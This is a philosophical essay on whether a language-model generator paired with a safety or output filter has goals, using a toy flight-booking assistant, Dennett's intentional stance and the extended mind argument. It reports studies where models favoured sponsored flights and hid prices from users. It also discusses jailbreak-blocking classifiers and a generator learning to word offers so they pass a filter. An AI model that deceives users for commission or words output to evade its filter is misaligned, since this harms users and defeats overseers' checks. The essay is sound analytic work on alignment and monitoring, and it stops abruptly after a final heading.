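# Whether an AI generator combined with an output filter has goals of its own

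## Generators, filters and three answers about what the pair wants

Many AI products combine two trained parts. The generator produces a proposed output, such as a paragraph of advice, a piece of code or a flight to book. The filter then releases or blocks it. Developers usually train the two on different data and for different purposes, and they often add the filter because the generator has a tendency they dislike and could not train away.

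Users encounter the generator and filter as a single assistant, and they say that it wants to sell them an upgrade or that it is trying to be careful. These remarks are goal ascriptions, in which people credit a system with a goal to predict or explain what it does. They are contentious even when the system is one model. In a composite of a generator and a filter, the parts may work against each other, and it is unclear whose goal the remark describes. The composite might have the generator's goals but be limited in acting on them, it might have a goal of its own, or the word "goal" might not apply. There are several tests for whether something has a goal, including the philosopher Daniel Dennett's intentional stance, which treats a system as a rational agent to predict its behavior, but most are meant for a single, undivided agent.

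### Two parts, two trainings

In most current products the generator is a large language model, a neural network that writes text a fragment at a time. The filter is often a classifier, a model that only sorts text into classes such as harmful and harmless. Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes in some detail how such filters are built. The company first wrote principles that separate permitted content (recipes for mustard) from forbidden content (recipes for mustard gas). With help from Claude, its own language model, it then produced many artificial prompts and answers across all these classes. It translated some of them and rewrote others in the style of known jailbreaks, which are prompts that get around a model's safety training. It trained the filters on this material, along with harmless queries from a contractor to reduce false alarms.

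The generator learned to answer people, while the filter learned to label text and was never rewarded for a good answer. They are "separately trained" in the sense that each got its dispositions from its own training, and a developer can replace one without retraining the other.

How much the filter changes the system's answers depends on the prompt. Anthropic ran 10,000 artificial jailbreak prompts against a version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet. The attacks succeeded 86% of the time without the filters and 4.4% of the time with them. On a sample of 5,000 ordinary conversations, the filters raised the refusal rate by only 0.38%, which was not statistically significant. Someone who saw only the ordinary conversations could hardly tell the filtered system from the generator alone.

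The separation is a matter of degree, though. Claude helped write the filter's training data. In a newer design from January 2026, Anthropic added probes, small classifiers that read the generator's internal states as it writes. Such a filter has its own training but uses the generator's computation, so it is debatable whether it counts as a second component. The related paper, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), also describes filters that judge a response in the context of the whole conversation, because attackers could exploit earlier filters that looked at outputs in isolation.

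### Blocking, resampling and ranking

A blocking filter, such as the one in Claude's programming interface, replaces a rejected output with a refusal. According to Anthropic's developer documentation page *Handle streaming refusals*, classifiers check the text as it streams out. When they detect a violation, the stream stops and the developer's program receives a refusal marker with a category such as "cyber", though a few harmless words may already have gone out. The page lists these stops separately from refusals that the model writes itself, which arrive as ordinary text. So when a user gets no answer, the cause may be either the filter or the model.

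When a resampling filter rejects a proposal, the generator makes a new one, and this repeats until one passes. Programmers use such loops for code and formal proofs, where a machine can check each attempt. The design works only if the generator produces acceptable output reasonably often. Anthropic warns developers that re-sending a refused request to the same model usually leads to another refusal, and suggests using a different model instead. A resampling loop would run for a long time in those cases, so real loops need a limit on the number of tries.

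A ranking filter scores several proposals and releases the one with the best score, a procedure called best-of-n. Anthropic's researchers experimented with it on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. Interconnects' *Claude 3.7 thonks and what's next for inference-time scaling* quotes the company's account, in which they sampled several independent lines of thought and picked one by majority vote, by asking a second language model, or with a learned scoring function. This kind of filter applies its own order to outputs that would all have passed a yes-or-no filter.

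### A booking assistant

For example, an online travel company might run a booking assistant whose generator favours flights that earn the company commission. On one route, flight A pays the most commission, B pays less and C pays the least. The generator offers A with probability 0.6, B with 0.3 and C with 0.1. Flight A hides a fee that the traveller discovers only at the end. The company has added a filter, trained to catch hidden fees, that always blocks A and lets B and C through.

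| Output | Generator alone | With a blocking filter | With a resampling filter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flight A | 0.6 | 0 | 0 |
| Flight B | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.75 |
| Flight C | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.25 |
| Refusal | 0 | 0.6 | 0 |

In the blocking column, the refusal gets A's probability. In the resampling column, B can go out on the first try (0.3), on the second after one rejected A (0.6 × 0.3), on the third after two (0.6 × 0.6 × 0.3), and so on. These probabilities add up to 0.3 / (1 − 0.6) = 0.75. The same calculation gives 0.25 for C. The generator needs two and a half tries on average.

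If the company allows only k tries, the chance that all of them produce A is 0.6 to the power k, which is 0.36 for two tries and about 0.08 for five. When that happens, the traveller still gets a refusal. With a single try, the resampling filter is the same as a blocking filter. B remains three times as likely as C however many tries are allowed, because the filter treats the two alike, but a ranking filter could change that ratio.

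Assistants like this generator are plausible. In *Ads in AI Chatbots?*, Wu, Liu and colleagues (2026) gave 23 language models standing instructions saying that the company would like to see sponsoring airlines prioritised, then asked them to recommend one of two flights. The sponsored flight cost almost twice as much as the other. Eighteen models recommended it more than half the time. Grok 4.1 Fast recommended it in 83% of trials and Claude 4.5 Opus in 28%. Some models also concealed prices when the comparison would have made the sponsor look bad, which is similar to the case of the hidden fee.

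*TourMart* (Liu, 2026) measured the effect on the buyer. The same simulated traveller judged the same travel package twice, once after a message from an assistant that knew about the commission and once after a plain factual description. The sales message raised acceptance by 7.7 percentage points with one model playing the traveller and by 3.5 with another. Those figures come from borderline packages and from travellers who were language models with a fixed decision rule, so they are weak evidence of how many real people such an assistant would sway.

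### From behaviour to goals

Each column of the table describes a policy, at least for this one route. A policy is the rule, possibly random, that gives a system's output for each situation. It doesn't explain why the system produces that output.

Someone who explains the policy by what the system prefers is attributing goals to it. The simplest such explanation uses a preference ranking, which orders the options from best to worst, perhaps with ties. A ranking must be consistent, so if A is above B and B is above C, then A is above C. The obvious ranking for the generator is A, B, C, which is also the order of the commissions.

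A utility function goes further than a ranking by giving every outcome a number, and the system then counts as trying to make that number high. Scores of 3, 2 and 1 for A, B and C give the same ranking as scores of 100, 2 and 1, but they differ in how much better A is, which matters when the system has to choose between gambles. If a lost sale scores zero, the system might have to choose between a certain sale of B and an even chance of selling A or nothing. Under the first set of scores, the gamble is worth 1.5 on average and B is worth 2, so the system would choose B. It would take the gamble under the second set, where the gamble is worth 50 and B is still worth 2.

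Inferring a preference ranking from a policy requires an assumption. A perfect maximiser of commission would always offer A, but the generator offers it only 60% of the time. The usual solution is to treat the choices as noisy and assume that more frequent choices are more preferred. Wu and colleagues did something similar in a follow-up experiment. They told the models the commission rate (1, 10 or 20%) and the user's wealth (from $400 to $200,000), calculated what each recommendation would be worth to the user and to the company, and fitted a regression to estimate how much weight the models gave to each.

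Such numbers deserve only limited trust. *Would a Large Language Model Pay Extra for a View?* (2026) reports a similar exercise, which infers from a model's choices how much it would pay for features of a trip. Larger models gave interpretable values, but hints that the user might like expensive options drove the values to extremes, and flattering descriptions inflated them. Some models also favoured whichever option was listed first. The paper advises against treating such assistants as "unconditional preference optimizers".

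With the blocking filter, the composite's most frequent output is the refusal, so the frequency rule implies that what the booking assistant wants most is to refuse. Hardly anyone would accept that, but the reason for rejecting it comes from knowing how the assistant works inside, which the outputs alone don't show.

### Who is trying?

Whether the pair has goals matters beyond philosophy because much of AI safety takes a subject with goals for granted. In *Clarifying “AI Alignment”* (2018), the alignment researcher Paul Christiano influentially defined an AI, A, as aligned with its operator, H, when "A is trying to do what H wants it to do". He meant this as a claim about the assistant's motives, not its knowledge or ability. An assistant that buys apples for H because it mistakenly believes H likes them is still aligned. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Christiano repeated the definition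 with "a system" as the subject that tries. Neither version specifies the boundaries of that subject.

Christiano conceded that it is unclear how to apply words like "intention" and "motive" to an AI, and warned against equating a system's incentives with its training objective. Evolution optimized humans for reproductive fitness, but it would still be wrong to say that a human's motive is to maximize it. A generator combined with a filter doesn't even have a single training objective to equate with its incentives, because each part was trained on a different objective and the two need not have been trained together.

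Where the boundary of A is drawn also affects what counts as progress on alignment. Christiano says in a postscript that alignment excludes techniques such as putting the AI in a secure box, because they cope with an AI's bad preferences rather than avoid them. If A is the generator, the filter is a kind of box, and adding it does nothing for alignment. If A is the composite, the filter is part of the system that does the trying, and adding it might turn a misaligned A into an aligned one without changing the generator's parameters.

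The post *“Aligned” foundation models don’t imply aligned systems* argues that alignment is a property of agents or systems, and that calling a model "aligned" is usually a type error, the programmer's term for applying an operation to the wrong kind of object. A model is a function, and something has to run it. The simplest system that does so takes a prompt and returns one fragment of text. A slightly larger one repeats this until the text is complete, and still larger ones add chat interfaces, internet access and loops in which the model acts over many steps. What is true of the small systems may not hold for the large ones. The post's concern is that a well-behaved model can be part of a harmful system. The booking assistant is the opposite case, since its generator mostly offers a hidden fee but the system as a whole never sells one.

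Recent definitions distinguish models from systems in the same way. In the glossary of *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), a system combines one or more models with other components, "such as user interfaces or content filters". Sun, Parker and colleagues (2026) reviewed the academic and regulatory literature and gave more exact definitions in *Defining AI Models and AI Systems*. They define a model as trained parameters and their architecture, and a system as one or more models, an interface to the outside, and the configuration that connects them. They add that "the capacity to act resides in the system, not in the model". In a game-playing AI, for example, the model produces probabilities for the possible moves and the surrounding system makes the move.

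By this standard the booking assistant is one system with two models in it, and the choice between refusing and resampling belongs to the configuration. That choice alone raises B from 0.3 to 0.75 without changing either model, so we shouldn't expect a list of the system's parts to tell us its goals. *Aligning Compound AI Systems via System-level DPO* (2025) argues similarly that in products that join, for instance, a language model to an image generator, aligning each component by itself is inadequate, because preferences about the whole do not split neatly into preferences about the components. *AI Safety is Stuck in Technical Terms* (2025) objects that a system defined as models, filters and interfaces is still too narrow, since it leaves out the user.

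People ascribe goals largely because they want to know about cases that nobody has tried, and the table above covers only one route and three flights. If behaviour is all that counts, the table is still a complete description of the booking assistant, and one could try to do without a subject that has the goals. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* defines alignment by intended "behaviour, goals, and values", though it notes that the current emphasis tends to be on behaviour.

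### What the three answers predict

Someone who knows both parts of the booking assistant completely can calculate what it will do without mentioning goals. The three answers matter to everyone else. For example, an airline might introduce a flight D that pays even more commission than A and has a hidden fee in a place where no flight in the filter's training data had one.

According to the constraint answer, the composite has the generator's goals, limited by the filter. The booking assistant is after commission and cannot always get it, a bit like a driver who slows down only where there are speed cameras. Whoever believes this should expect D to go out often, because the filter is an obstacle and the obstacle has a gap. They should also expect A to return to the top as soon as the company switches the filter off. And if the company later installs a more capable generator, one that can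 learn from rejections, they should expect it to find descriptions of A that pass. (The generator in the example only draws from fixed probabilities and will not learn anything.)

According to the new-objective answer, the composite has a goal that neither part has alone. A natural candidate is to sell the best-paying flight among those with an honest price. The generator lacks this goal, since it offers A more than anything else, and the filter lacks it too, since it treats B and C alike. On this view, D should stay rare, because a hidden fee counts against a flight wherever the airline hides it. If A's airline started to print its fee openly, A should come back and lead the list. The constraint answer predicts the same result in this second case, so the case doesn't help decide between the answers.

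Companies are a familiar example of the idea that a whole can pursue something none of its parts pursues. In the discussion under *“Aligned” foundation models don’t imply aligned systems*, a commenter imagines a gym chain whose chief executive sets one target for time spent on customer service and another for cancellations. Staff keep testing phone menus against both targets. After enough rounds, the chain has a menu so confusing that it keeps members from cancelling, although nobody decided to build one. The post's author was not convinced, and replied that managers can and do design such menus on purpose, and that a company openly aiming for the result would do at least as well.

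According to the no-goal answer, nobody can coherently ascribe a goal to the composite. It consists of a generator with one tendency, a filter with another, and a rule for combining them. A defender of this answer would make predictions about flight D from how often the generator proposes it and how likely the filter is to catch it, rather than from the assistant's aims.

If the no-goal answer is right, the composite's choices will eventually fail to fit any ranking. With a suitable filter, for example, the assistant might prefer B to C when A is available but C to B when it isn't, even though B and C haven't changed. People sometimes choose this way too, and nobody concludes that they have no goals, so a defender of the no-goal answer also has to say how much inconsistency rules out having goals.

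## Ascribing goals by how well they predict

According to Dennett, if treating a system as a rational agent with certain goals is a good way to predict what it will do next, then the system has those goals, regardless of what it is made of or how many parts it has. The system can behave inconsistently and still have goals, as long as the predictions remain useful.

### Three stances

Dennett's *True Believers* (1981) distinguishes three ways of predicting a system. Taking the physical stance means predicting from the system's material and the laws of nature, as a cook does when predicting what will happen to a pot left on the burner. Taking the design stance means ignoring the material and assuming the system will work as designed, which is how almost anyone can tell when an alarm clock will ring without knowing whether it runs on a spring or a battery. Taking the intentional stance means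 treating the system as a rational agent, working out what it ought to believe and want given its situation, and predicting that it will act to get what it wants.

Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. In *Intentional Systems* (1971), he pointed out that the best programs were already too complex for even their designers to predict from the design. An opponent can predict the moves better by asking which move is most rational, given the computer's goals (checkmate, winning pieces), its constraints (the rules and the position) and its information. Dennett lists goals and constraints separately, and much of the disagreement about the booking assistant is over whether avoiding hidden fees is a goal or a constraint.

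Dennett added that a designer might divide such a computer into "strategy-generators and consequence-testers". That is close to a generator and a filter, but the opponent still does best to treat the machine as one player. So having one part that proposes and another that tests does not rule out ascribing goals to the whole.

By 1981 Dennett had turned the strategy into a criterion. Any system whose behaviour it predicts "reliably and voluminously" really has beliefs and desires, and the most predictive interpretation determines which ones. Lederman and Mahowald (2024), in *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?*, break the standard into accuracy, power (how many different circumstances the predictions cover) and tractability (how easy they are to derive). Saying that an apple falls because it wants to reach the ground is tractable but has no power, because nobody can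 say independently when the apple wants this. If we say that a woman wants coffee, we can predict that she will probably refuse a fifth cup and buy another tomorrow. An ascription has to do well enough on all three together, and what counts as enough depends on the rival explanations.

Researchers who study AI agents already use this criterion. *Trilemma* (2026), which examines how agents choose between honesty, confidentiality and finishing a task, uses it to justify talking about deception and trust. The paper reports that in its experiments, inferring a goal from the first half of an agent's run usually made forecasts of the second half far better. It makes no claim about humanlike mental states.

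### Patterns and compression

Behaviour must have some order to be predicted well. In *Real Patterns*, Dennett (1991) gave a test for whether that order is real. He printed frames of 900 dots, each showing five black squares on white, and added different amounts of random noise. Sending a frame dot by dot takes 900 bits. A frame with little noise has a much shorter description, such as "ten black, ten white, and so on, except for these dots". In the noisiest frame, the list of exceptions is so long that this kind of description saves nothing. On this account, a pattern is real if some description of the data is shorter than a bit-by-bit listing, whether or not anyone has found that description.

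The same arithmetic works for the booking assistant. With the resampling filter, which releases B with probability 0.75 and C with probability 0.25, someone who knows only that there are three flights needs log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, to record each booking, and 1,585 bits to record a log of 1,000. Someone who knows the probabilities needs −0.75 log₂ 0.75 − 0.25 log₂ 0.25, or about 0.81 bits, per booking, and 811 bits for the same log. The log has a real pattern, and describing it takes only a few more words.

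We don't need to ascribe a goal to predict that pattern, since the table of probabilities shortens the description just as much. Ascribing a goal becomes useful when the company serves 500 routes. A table then needs 500 rows, while "it wants commission" covers every route in one line for anyone who has the list of commissions.

A short description can be useful even though it usually gets some cases wrong. Dennett illustrates this with the Game of Life, a grid of cells that switch on and off by one simple rule. In principle, somebody could build a chess-playing computer on a grid of about ten trillion cells. An observer could predict its next move without error by working through trillions of cells for many thousands of steps. The observer could instead assume it will play White's best move, which takes far less work but is occasionally wrong.

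### A contest over the booking assistant

We can compare three descriptions of the booking assistant by how well they predict its behavior. In the "blocked seller" description, the assistant wants commission but cannot sell flight A. This is the simplest form of the constraint answer. In the "honest seller" description, which matches the new-objective answer, the assistant wants commission from flights without hidden fees. The two-part description ascribes no goal to the generator and filter together, but lists how often the generator proposes each flight, how likely the filter is to reject it, and what happens after a rejection.

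With the blocking filter, both seller descriptions predict badly. The assistant refuses 60% of the time, and a refusal earns nothing. A rational agent that wanted commission and couldn't sell A would offer B. Adding that this agent never learns would give up most of the assumption that it is rational. Dennett describes people giving up the same assumption about each other. When they can find no reasons in someone's behaviour, they may rely on known patterns of response instead, which is a kind of design stance. The two-part description therefore predicts the blocking version much better.

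With the resampling filter, both seller descriptions predict B and are right three times in four. They make the same predictions on the present route, so only a change to the setup can distinguish them. Each change in the table below starts from the original three flights. In every case, the generator offers the best-paying flight with probability 0.6, the next with 0.3 and the last with 0.1, and there is no limit on tries. The entries show which flight each description predicts the system will output most often.

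| Change | Blocked seller | Honest seller | Two-part description |
|---|---|---|---|
| E replaces C; it pays more than B and has no hidden fee | E | E | E |
| F replaces A; it pays best and hides its fee exactly as A did | F | B | B |
| D replaces A; it pays best and hides its fee in an unfamiliar place | D | B | D or B, depending on the filter |
| The company's rule now counts a charge on B as a hidden fee; same filter | B | C | B |
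| The same new rule, with a retrained filter | B | C | C |
| The company removes the filter | A | B | A |

For flight E, all three descriptions predict correctly, but the two seller descriptions need less information, only the commissions and the fees. Flight F favors the honest-seller description. Someone defending the blocked-seller description can say that the assistant cannot sell A "or anything like it", but they have to look at the filter to find out what counts as like A.

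Flight D's share of the bookings depends on how often the filter catches it. If the filter catches D 20% of the time, the generator gets it through with probability 0.48 on each try, against 0.4 for B and C together, so D makes up 0.48 / 0.88, or about 55%, of the bookings. If the filter catches it 90% of the time, D's share falls to 13%. D and B are booked equally often when the filter catches D half the time. The blocked-seller description therefore predicts the bookings better below that rate and the honest-seller description above it, but neither description includes the rate.

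After the rule changes, B keeps going out until someone retrains the filter, so the honest-seller description predicts wrongly. A defender of that description might say that the assistant hasn't heard about the new rule, which is how people usually explain a person's odd behaviour, but this is less convincing if the company has put the rule in the assistant's instructions. After retraining, only C can pass, and the honest-seller description predicts correctly. Only the two-part description also predicts that the assistant has become slow. It now needs ten proposals on average instead of two and a half, and with a limit of five tries it would turn away 59% of travellers (0.9 to the fifth power), which would be strange behaviour for any seller.

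Removing the filter favours the blocked seller, since A returns to 60%, although one could object that what remains is a different system.

The two-part description is never wrong because the example was built from those two parts. Dennett accepts that the physical stance generally predicts better than the design stance, and the design stance better than the intentional stance, but the better predictions take more work. In the toy example, that work involves only a handful of probabilities, so there is little reason to use a simpler description. Nobody has a list of such probabilities for a large language model that can write any sentence about any flight.

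In practice, people explain the output by saying that the generator favours flights with high commissions, which treats the generator as an agent. Dennett compares this to taking out a loan, because a theory that explains a system by giving one of its parts goals or understanding must later explain that part without them. So people who describe a real product as two parts usually take the design stance toward the pair and the intentional stance toward the generator. They can deny that the pair has any goals and still need to ascribe one to a component.

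### A skilled generator and a random one

How much each part contributes to the composite's goals depends on which part selects the output. Suppose a highly capable generator plans whole trips, compares hundreds of fares and adjusts its advice to each traveller, always to earn commission. Hidden fees are rare on its routes, and the filter rejects one proposal in a thousand. Recording which proposals the filter rejected would take only about 11 bits per thousand proposals. Predictions that ignore the filter are almost as accurate as those that include it, so by Dennett's criterion the composite has the generator's goals and the filter counts as noise.

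This verdict holds only for typical cases. Anthropic's filters hardly changed ordinary conversations but stopped most jailbreaks, so anyone predicting how the system responds to attackers has to account for the filters. A filter that almost never fires may fire in the cases people most want to predict, in which case the choice of description depends on which cases one needs to predict.

At the other extreme, the generator picks flights at random. On the original route it would propose A, B and C equally often, and the resampling filter would release B and C half the time each. The best short description is now that the assistant avoids hidden fees, with no mention of commission.

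A filter that ranks proposals can bring commission back into the goal ascribed to the system. Suppose there are 1,000 flights, the generator draws from them at random, and the filter scores each proposal by its commission, or zero if it finds a hidden fee, and outputs the one with the highest score. With one proposal, the system has a 1% chance of choosing one of the ten best-scoring flights. With n proposals the chance is 1 − 0.99ⁿ, which is 63% for 100 proposals and more than 99% for 500. The generator and filter stay the same, but "it wants a well-paying flight without a hidden fee" goes from useless to almost perfect as a predictor of the output as the number of proposals rises.

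The constraint answer doesn't apply to this composite, because its generator has no goal to constrain. It is less clear whether the new-objective answer applies. The composite's goal is more or less the filter's scoring rule, put into effect through the generator's proposals, so its content is hardly new. Still, one might say that only the composite pursues that goal, because a filter by itself never books a flight.

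A nearly random source can also look purposeful when something else selects which of its outputs count. Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025), in *Lessons from a Chimp*, draw this lesson from attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. Researchers wrote down the most impressive combinations of signs and rarely asked how many would occur by chance. When the psychologist Herbert Terrace recorded his chimpanzee Nim systematically, he found that the trainers had been prompting the signs without noticing. Nim may have signed more or less at random until food arrived. Summerfield and colleagues see a similar risk in research on AI "scheming", where observers may credit models with hidden goals without first stating a more mundane explanation to test against.

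For the booking assistant, the two-part description is that mundane explanation. A log in which the generator proposes A, then A again, then B is three draws from the same distribution, though it may look like a salesman giving way only under pressure. The two accounts predict different behavior with the next customer. A salesman who has just lost two sales of A should be less likely to try it again, while the generator will propose it exactly as often as before.

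### The thermostat

Many philosophers think Dennett's criterion is too cheap. A thermostat switches the boiler on when the room is cold, and one can predict it well by saying that it wants the room at 20 degrees and believes that the boiler will warm it. If that is enough for having desires, they have become very common. It may get worse, as Dennett himself noticed. The lectern in a lecture hall behaves exactly like a rational agent that believes it stands at the centre of the civilized world and wants to stay there. (There are now theorems to the effect that some goal will fit any behaviour at all.)

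Dennett excludes the lectern because ascribing desires to it gives no new predictive power. Anyone who does so already knows that the lectern will stay put, and chooses its desires to match. Ascribing a goal to the booking assistant fails in the same way if somebody infers the goal from the table of outputs and uses it only to reproduce the table.

Dennett grants the thermostat a few beliefs and desires of a very thin kind, and argues that it differs from us in degree. The same device could control the water level in a tank or the speed of a train, so hardly anything about it makes its states concern heat. Dennett then imagines giving it eyes to see people shivering, some knowledge of geography, and the ability to buy its own fuel. Each addition leaves fewer other jobs the mechanism could do and fewer ways to interpret its states. He sees no point at which real beliefs and desires suddenly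 appear.

Jonathan Bennett, a philosopher who sides with Dennett on most of this, thought the concession unnecessary. In *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally* (1993), he proposes that we ascribe wants only when they unify behaviour that nothing simpler unifies. If a sea creature waves its tentacles toward its mouth whenever it detects a certain chemical, that rule covers the facts and ascribing hunger adds nothing. A want for food does unify the behaviour of an animal that digs, climbs and stalks in response to many different sights and smells, if all these situations have in common is that the animal can do something in them to get food. Bennett argues that thermostats fail this test and that this is why talk of their desires irritates people.

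Bennett's condition is useful here because it distinguishes between filters that might agree on every flight so far. One filter might reject any offer that contains the words "service charge". Another might reject fees in small print, in preselected seats, in exchange rates and in several languages, where the offers share nothing except that the traveller ends up paying more than the quoted price. A rule about two words describes everything the first filter does, so we don't need the honest seller to explain it. The second is hard to describe without mentioning hidden fees. Flight D also matters so much in the contest for this reason, since a filter that catches fees in places that are new to it is probably more like the second.

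The toy generator itself, with three fixed probabilities on one route, is not much closer than the thermostat to meeting Bennett's condition. It starts to meet the condition only if its bias toward commission appears across many routes and in many forms, such as the order of a list or the wording of a recommendation.

### Goals and the observer

Another objection is that the stance makes a system's goals depend on who is predicting it. The company's engineers can predict the booking assistant from its two parts, while a traveller has to treat it as a salesman. It would be odd if the assistant had a goal relative to the traveller but not relative to the engineers. Dennett invited this reading in 1971, when he wrote that a thing is an intentional system only in relation to the strategies of someone trying to predict it.

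Ten years later Dennett admitted this and tried to correct it. He replied that people are free to take the stance or not, but how well it would work if they did is an objective fact. Lederman and Mahowald make the same point with ELIZA, a simple chatbot from the 1960s. A user who sincerely believed that beliefs and desires best explained ELIZA's replies would be wrong, because treating it as a lookup table is more accurate and also explains its blunders.

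The harder case is an observer who knows enough to predict a system without ascribing goals to it. Dennett adapts a thought experiment by the philosopher Robert Nozick, in which Martians predict human beings entirely from physics. They watch a stockbroker order 500 shares of General Motors, having calculated every movement of his fingers and vocal cords in advance. Dennett thinks they still miss something if they don't see that countless other movements, even by other people, would have placed the same order and had the same effect on the market. In his view, this pattern exists whether or not the Martians care about it.

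An engineer who traced every computation in the booking assistant would be in the Martians' position. They could predict the exact text of tomorrow's offer and still not notice that a different wording, or another language model trained to have the same tendencies, would have sold the same flight. This reply seems to show that a list of computations can leave out a pattern in the composite's behaviour. It doesn't show that the pattern is a goal of the composite, because the two-part description also ignores wording and applies to another generator with the same tendencies.

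Not everyone who uses the stance accepts the stronger claim. Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026), in *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, present it as a pragmatic strategy that assumes nothing about a system's real nature, and they want independent evidence before anyone says that a language model has intentions. Their view is compatible with Dennett's position in 1971, when he set aside whether chess computers really have desires. From 1981 on, he thought that if ascribing desires to a system predicts its behavior well, there is no further fact about whether it really has them.

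### Two descriptions that fit equally well

If we decide which goals a system has by how well they predict its behaviour, two descriptions might do equally well. In the table, the honest-seller and blocked-seller descriptions are each right about three of the six changes, and flight D could count for either. The tie depends partly on which changes the table lists. The honest-seller description would do better if the company retrained its filter promptly, and the blocked-seller description would do better if it often switched the filter off. But a longer list might not break the tie.

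Dennett thinks that such ties can be permanent. He imagines two observers, Jones and Brown, who bet on what comes next in a series. Each has found a different pattern and allows for some errors. Both get rich, so both patterns are real, even though Jones and Brown disagree about which events are pattern and which are noise. He then applies this to two observers who interpret a woman called Ella differently. They agree about most of what she does but disagree about whether she will kill herself. If she does, one observer has lost an important bet. Dennett denies that this alone refutes that observer's interpretation, because the other may have lost just as many bets elsewhere.

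Dennett contrasts this with the philosopher Donald Davidson's milder view that two equally good interpretations of a person are like the Fahrenheit and Celsius scales, which give different numbers for the same temperature without really disagreeing. The booking assistant can illustrate both views. On the original route, the two sellers differ only in wording, as the two scales do. When D or a new fee rule arrives, the sellers make different predictions, as in Ella's case.

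The two sellers can be revised so that they agree again and both fit every row of the table. The blocked seller now wants commission but cannot sell whatever the filter rejects. The honest seller now wants commission from fee-free flights and relies on the filter to see the fees. When the filter misses D, the honest seller mistakes D for a fee-free flight. When the company removes the filter, the honest seller can no longer see the fees, so it sells A believing it has none.

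Different goals can predict the same behaviour when paired with different beliefs. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) observes that many combinations of beliefs and goals may give identical predictions in all the situations we care about, and that there may be no fact about which combination the system has. We can be fairly sure that a dog wants the food on the table, so we can work out from its behaviour whether it believes anyone is watching. A language model's goals and beliefs are both uncertain, so it is harder to infer either from its behaviour.

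Dennett holds that one should credit a system with the relevant truths its experience has made available to it, and explain how any false belief arose. The loss of its filter can explain why an honest seller fails to see A's fee, so ascribing that false belief isn't absurd. It would become absurd if the generator showed in other ways that it registers the fee. If the generator worded its offers to draw attention away from A's fee, much as some of the models in Wu and colleagues' tests hid prices, it could hardly be mistaking A for a fee-free flight. Interpreting the seller as honest would then require an increasingly elaborate set of false beliefs.

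Dennett expected such ties to be negligible for human beings, whose behaviour is so rich that two very different interpretations will rarely both fit it. He borrows a comparison from the computer scientist John McCarthy, who noted that the longer a coded message is, the less likely it is to have two unrelated solutions. An assistant that only chooses among three flights is like a very short message, and it would give observers far more to interpret if it also handled refunds, complaints and hotel bookings.

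## Whether the filter belongs to the agent or to its surroundings

The revised blocked-seller account treats the filter as an obstacle in the agent's surroundings, like a shop that refuses to stock flight A, while the revised honest-seller account treats it as something closer to eyesight, because the assistant uses it to notice hidden fees. Both accounts fit the same bookings because the bookings don't depend on where one draws the agent's boundary.

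### Two boundaries, the same bookings

Suppose the generator proposes flight x with probability g(x). The filter lets x through with probability f(x) and otherwise sends a refusal, R. The traveller receives y, which is either x or R, and y leads to an outcome o, such as a sale or an abandoned search, with probability w(o | y).

If the generator alone is the agent, the filter is part of its world. Proposing x then leads to o with probability f(x)·w(o | x) + (1 − f(x))·w(o | R). Summing over all flights, the overall probability of o is

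Σ g(x) · [ f(x)·w(o | x) + (1 − f(x))·w(o | R) ].

If the composite is the agent, its world contains only the traveller. It releases flight x with probability g(x)·f(x) and refuses with probability Σ g(x)·(1 − f(x)), so the overall probability of o is

Σ [ g(x)·f(x) ] · w(o | x) + [ Σ g(x)·(1 − f(x)) ] · w(o | R).

The two expressions are equal once the brackets are multiplied out. For example, if the traveller buys half of the flights on offer, the chance of selling B is 0.3 × (1 × 0.5) = 0.15 with the filter in the world and (0.3 × 1) × 0.5 = 0.15 with the filter in the agent.

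The same holds for resampling. If the filter is part of the surroundings, the generator acts two and a half times per customer on average, in an environment that repeatedly prompts it for another flight. Treating the filter as part of the agent instead gives a composite that acts once per customer and picks B three times in four.

Observing more bookings can't show whether the filter belongs to the agent or to its surroundings. Experiments don't help either, because both descriptions predict the same sales after the filter is removed, even though the removal changes the agent in one description and its surroundings in the other.

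Where we draw the boundary matters when we infer goals from the bookings. If a seller never sells A, we take this as a sign of reluctance only if the seller could have sold it. If the filter is part of the world, the agent couldn't have sold A, so the missing sales aren't evidence of what it wants. But it proposed A 60% of the time, which suggests that it wants commission and leads to the constraint answer. If the filter is part of the agent, the agent could have offered A and never did. That looks like an aversion to hidden fees and, together with the preference for B over C, leads to the new-objective answer. Choosing between the two answers by drawing a boundary therefore requires a reason for the boundary that doesn't already assume a goal.

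### Reliable coupling

The best-known argument for a wide boundary comes from *The Extended Mind* (1998), by the philosophers Clark and Chalmers. Their example is Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and keeps what he needs to remember in a notebook. He wants to visit a museum, looks up the address and walks to 53rd Street. Inga, who has a normal memory, recalls the address and walks there too. Clark and Chalmers argue that the notebook does for Otto what memory does for Inga, so Otto believes the museum is at that address even before he looks it up. In their view, a process outside the head counts as thinking if it would count as thinking inside the head.

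This principle seems to favour including the filter. A language model might reject flight A because of the fee during its own reasoning, before it answers. Few people would say this happened in the model's surroundings, and the filter does the same job from outside the network.

Clark and Chalmers list four features that make Otto's case a clear one. He rarely acts without the notebook when it is relevant, he can easily get at the information, he automatically endorses what he reads, and he consciously endorsed it in the past. They are less sure that the fourth is necessary. The filter does better than the notebook on the first feature, because the assistant never sends an offer without a check, whereas Otto doesn't have his notebook in the shower. The filter does worse on endorsement, because Otto accepts the address in his notebook and acts on it, but the generator keeps proposing A at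 the same rate however often the filter rejects it. It was the company that endorsed the filter. One could reply that the composite endorses the filter's verdicts because it always acts on them, but this assumes that the composite is the agent.

Clark and Chalmers mainly discuss beliefs, but they suggest that a waiter who remembers a regular customer's favourite meals might also hold some of the customer's desires, provided the customer trusts and relies on the waiter. The filter is more like a waiter who refuses to bring what the customer ordered, and such a waiter is less plausibly part of the customer.

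"The Extended Mind" argues that removing the external part makes the whole less competent, as removing part of a brain would. Without the blocking filter, the share of travellers who get an offer from the booking assistant rises from 40% to 100%, while the share of offers without hidden fees falls from 100% to 40%. The assistant becomes less competent if its goal is to make only honest offers, but more competent if its goal is to make offers to as many travellers as possible. We would therefore have to know its goal before we could use this test to decide whether the filter is part of it.

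The extended mind is itself controversial. Gertler, another philosopher, argues against the view that such outside objects partly constitute the mind.

### Whether the verdict returns to the generator

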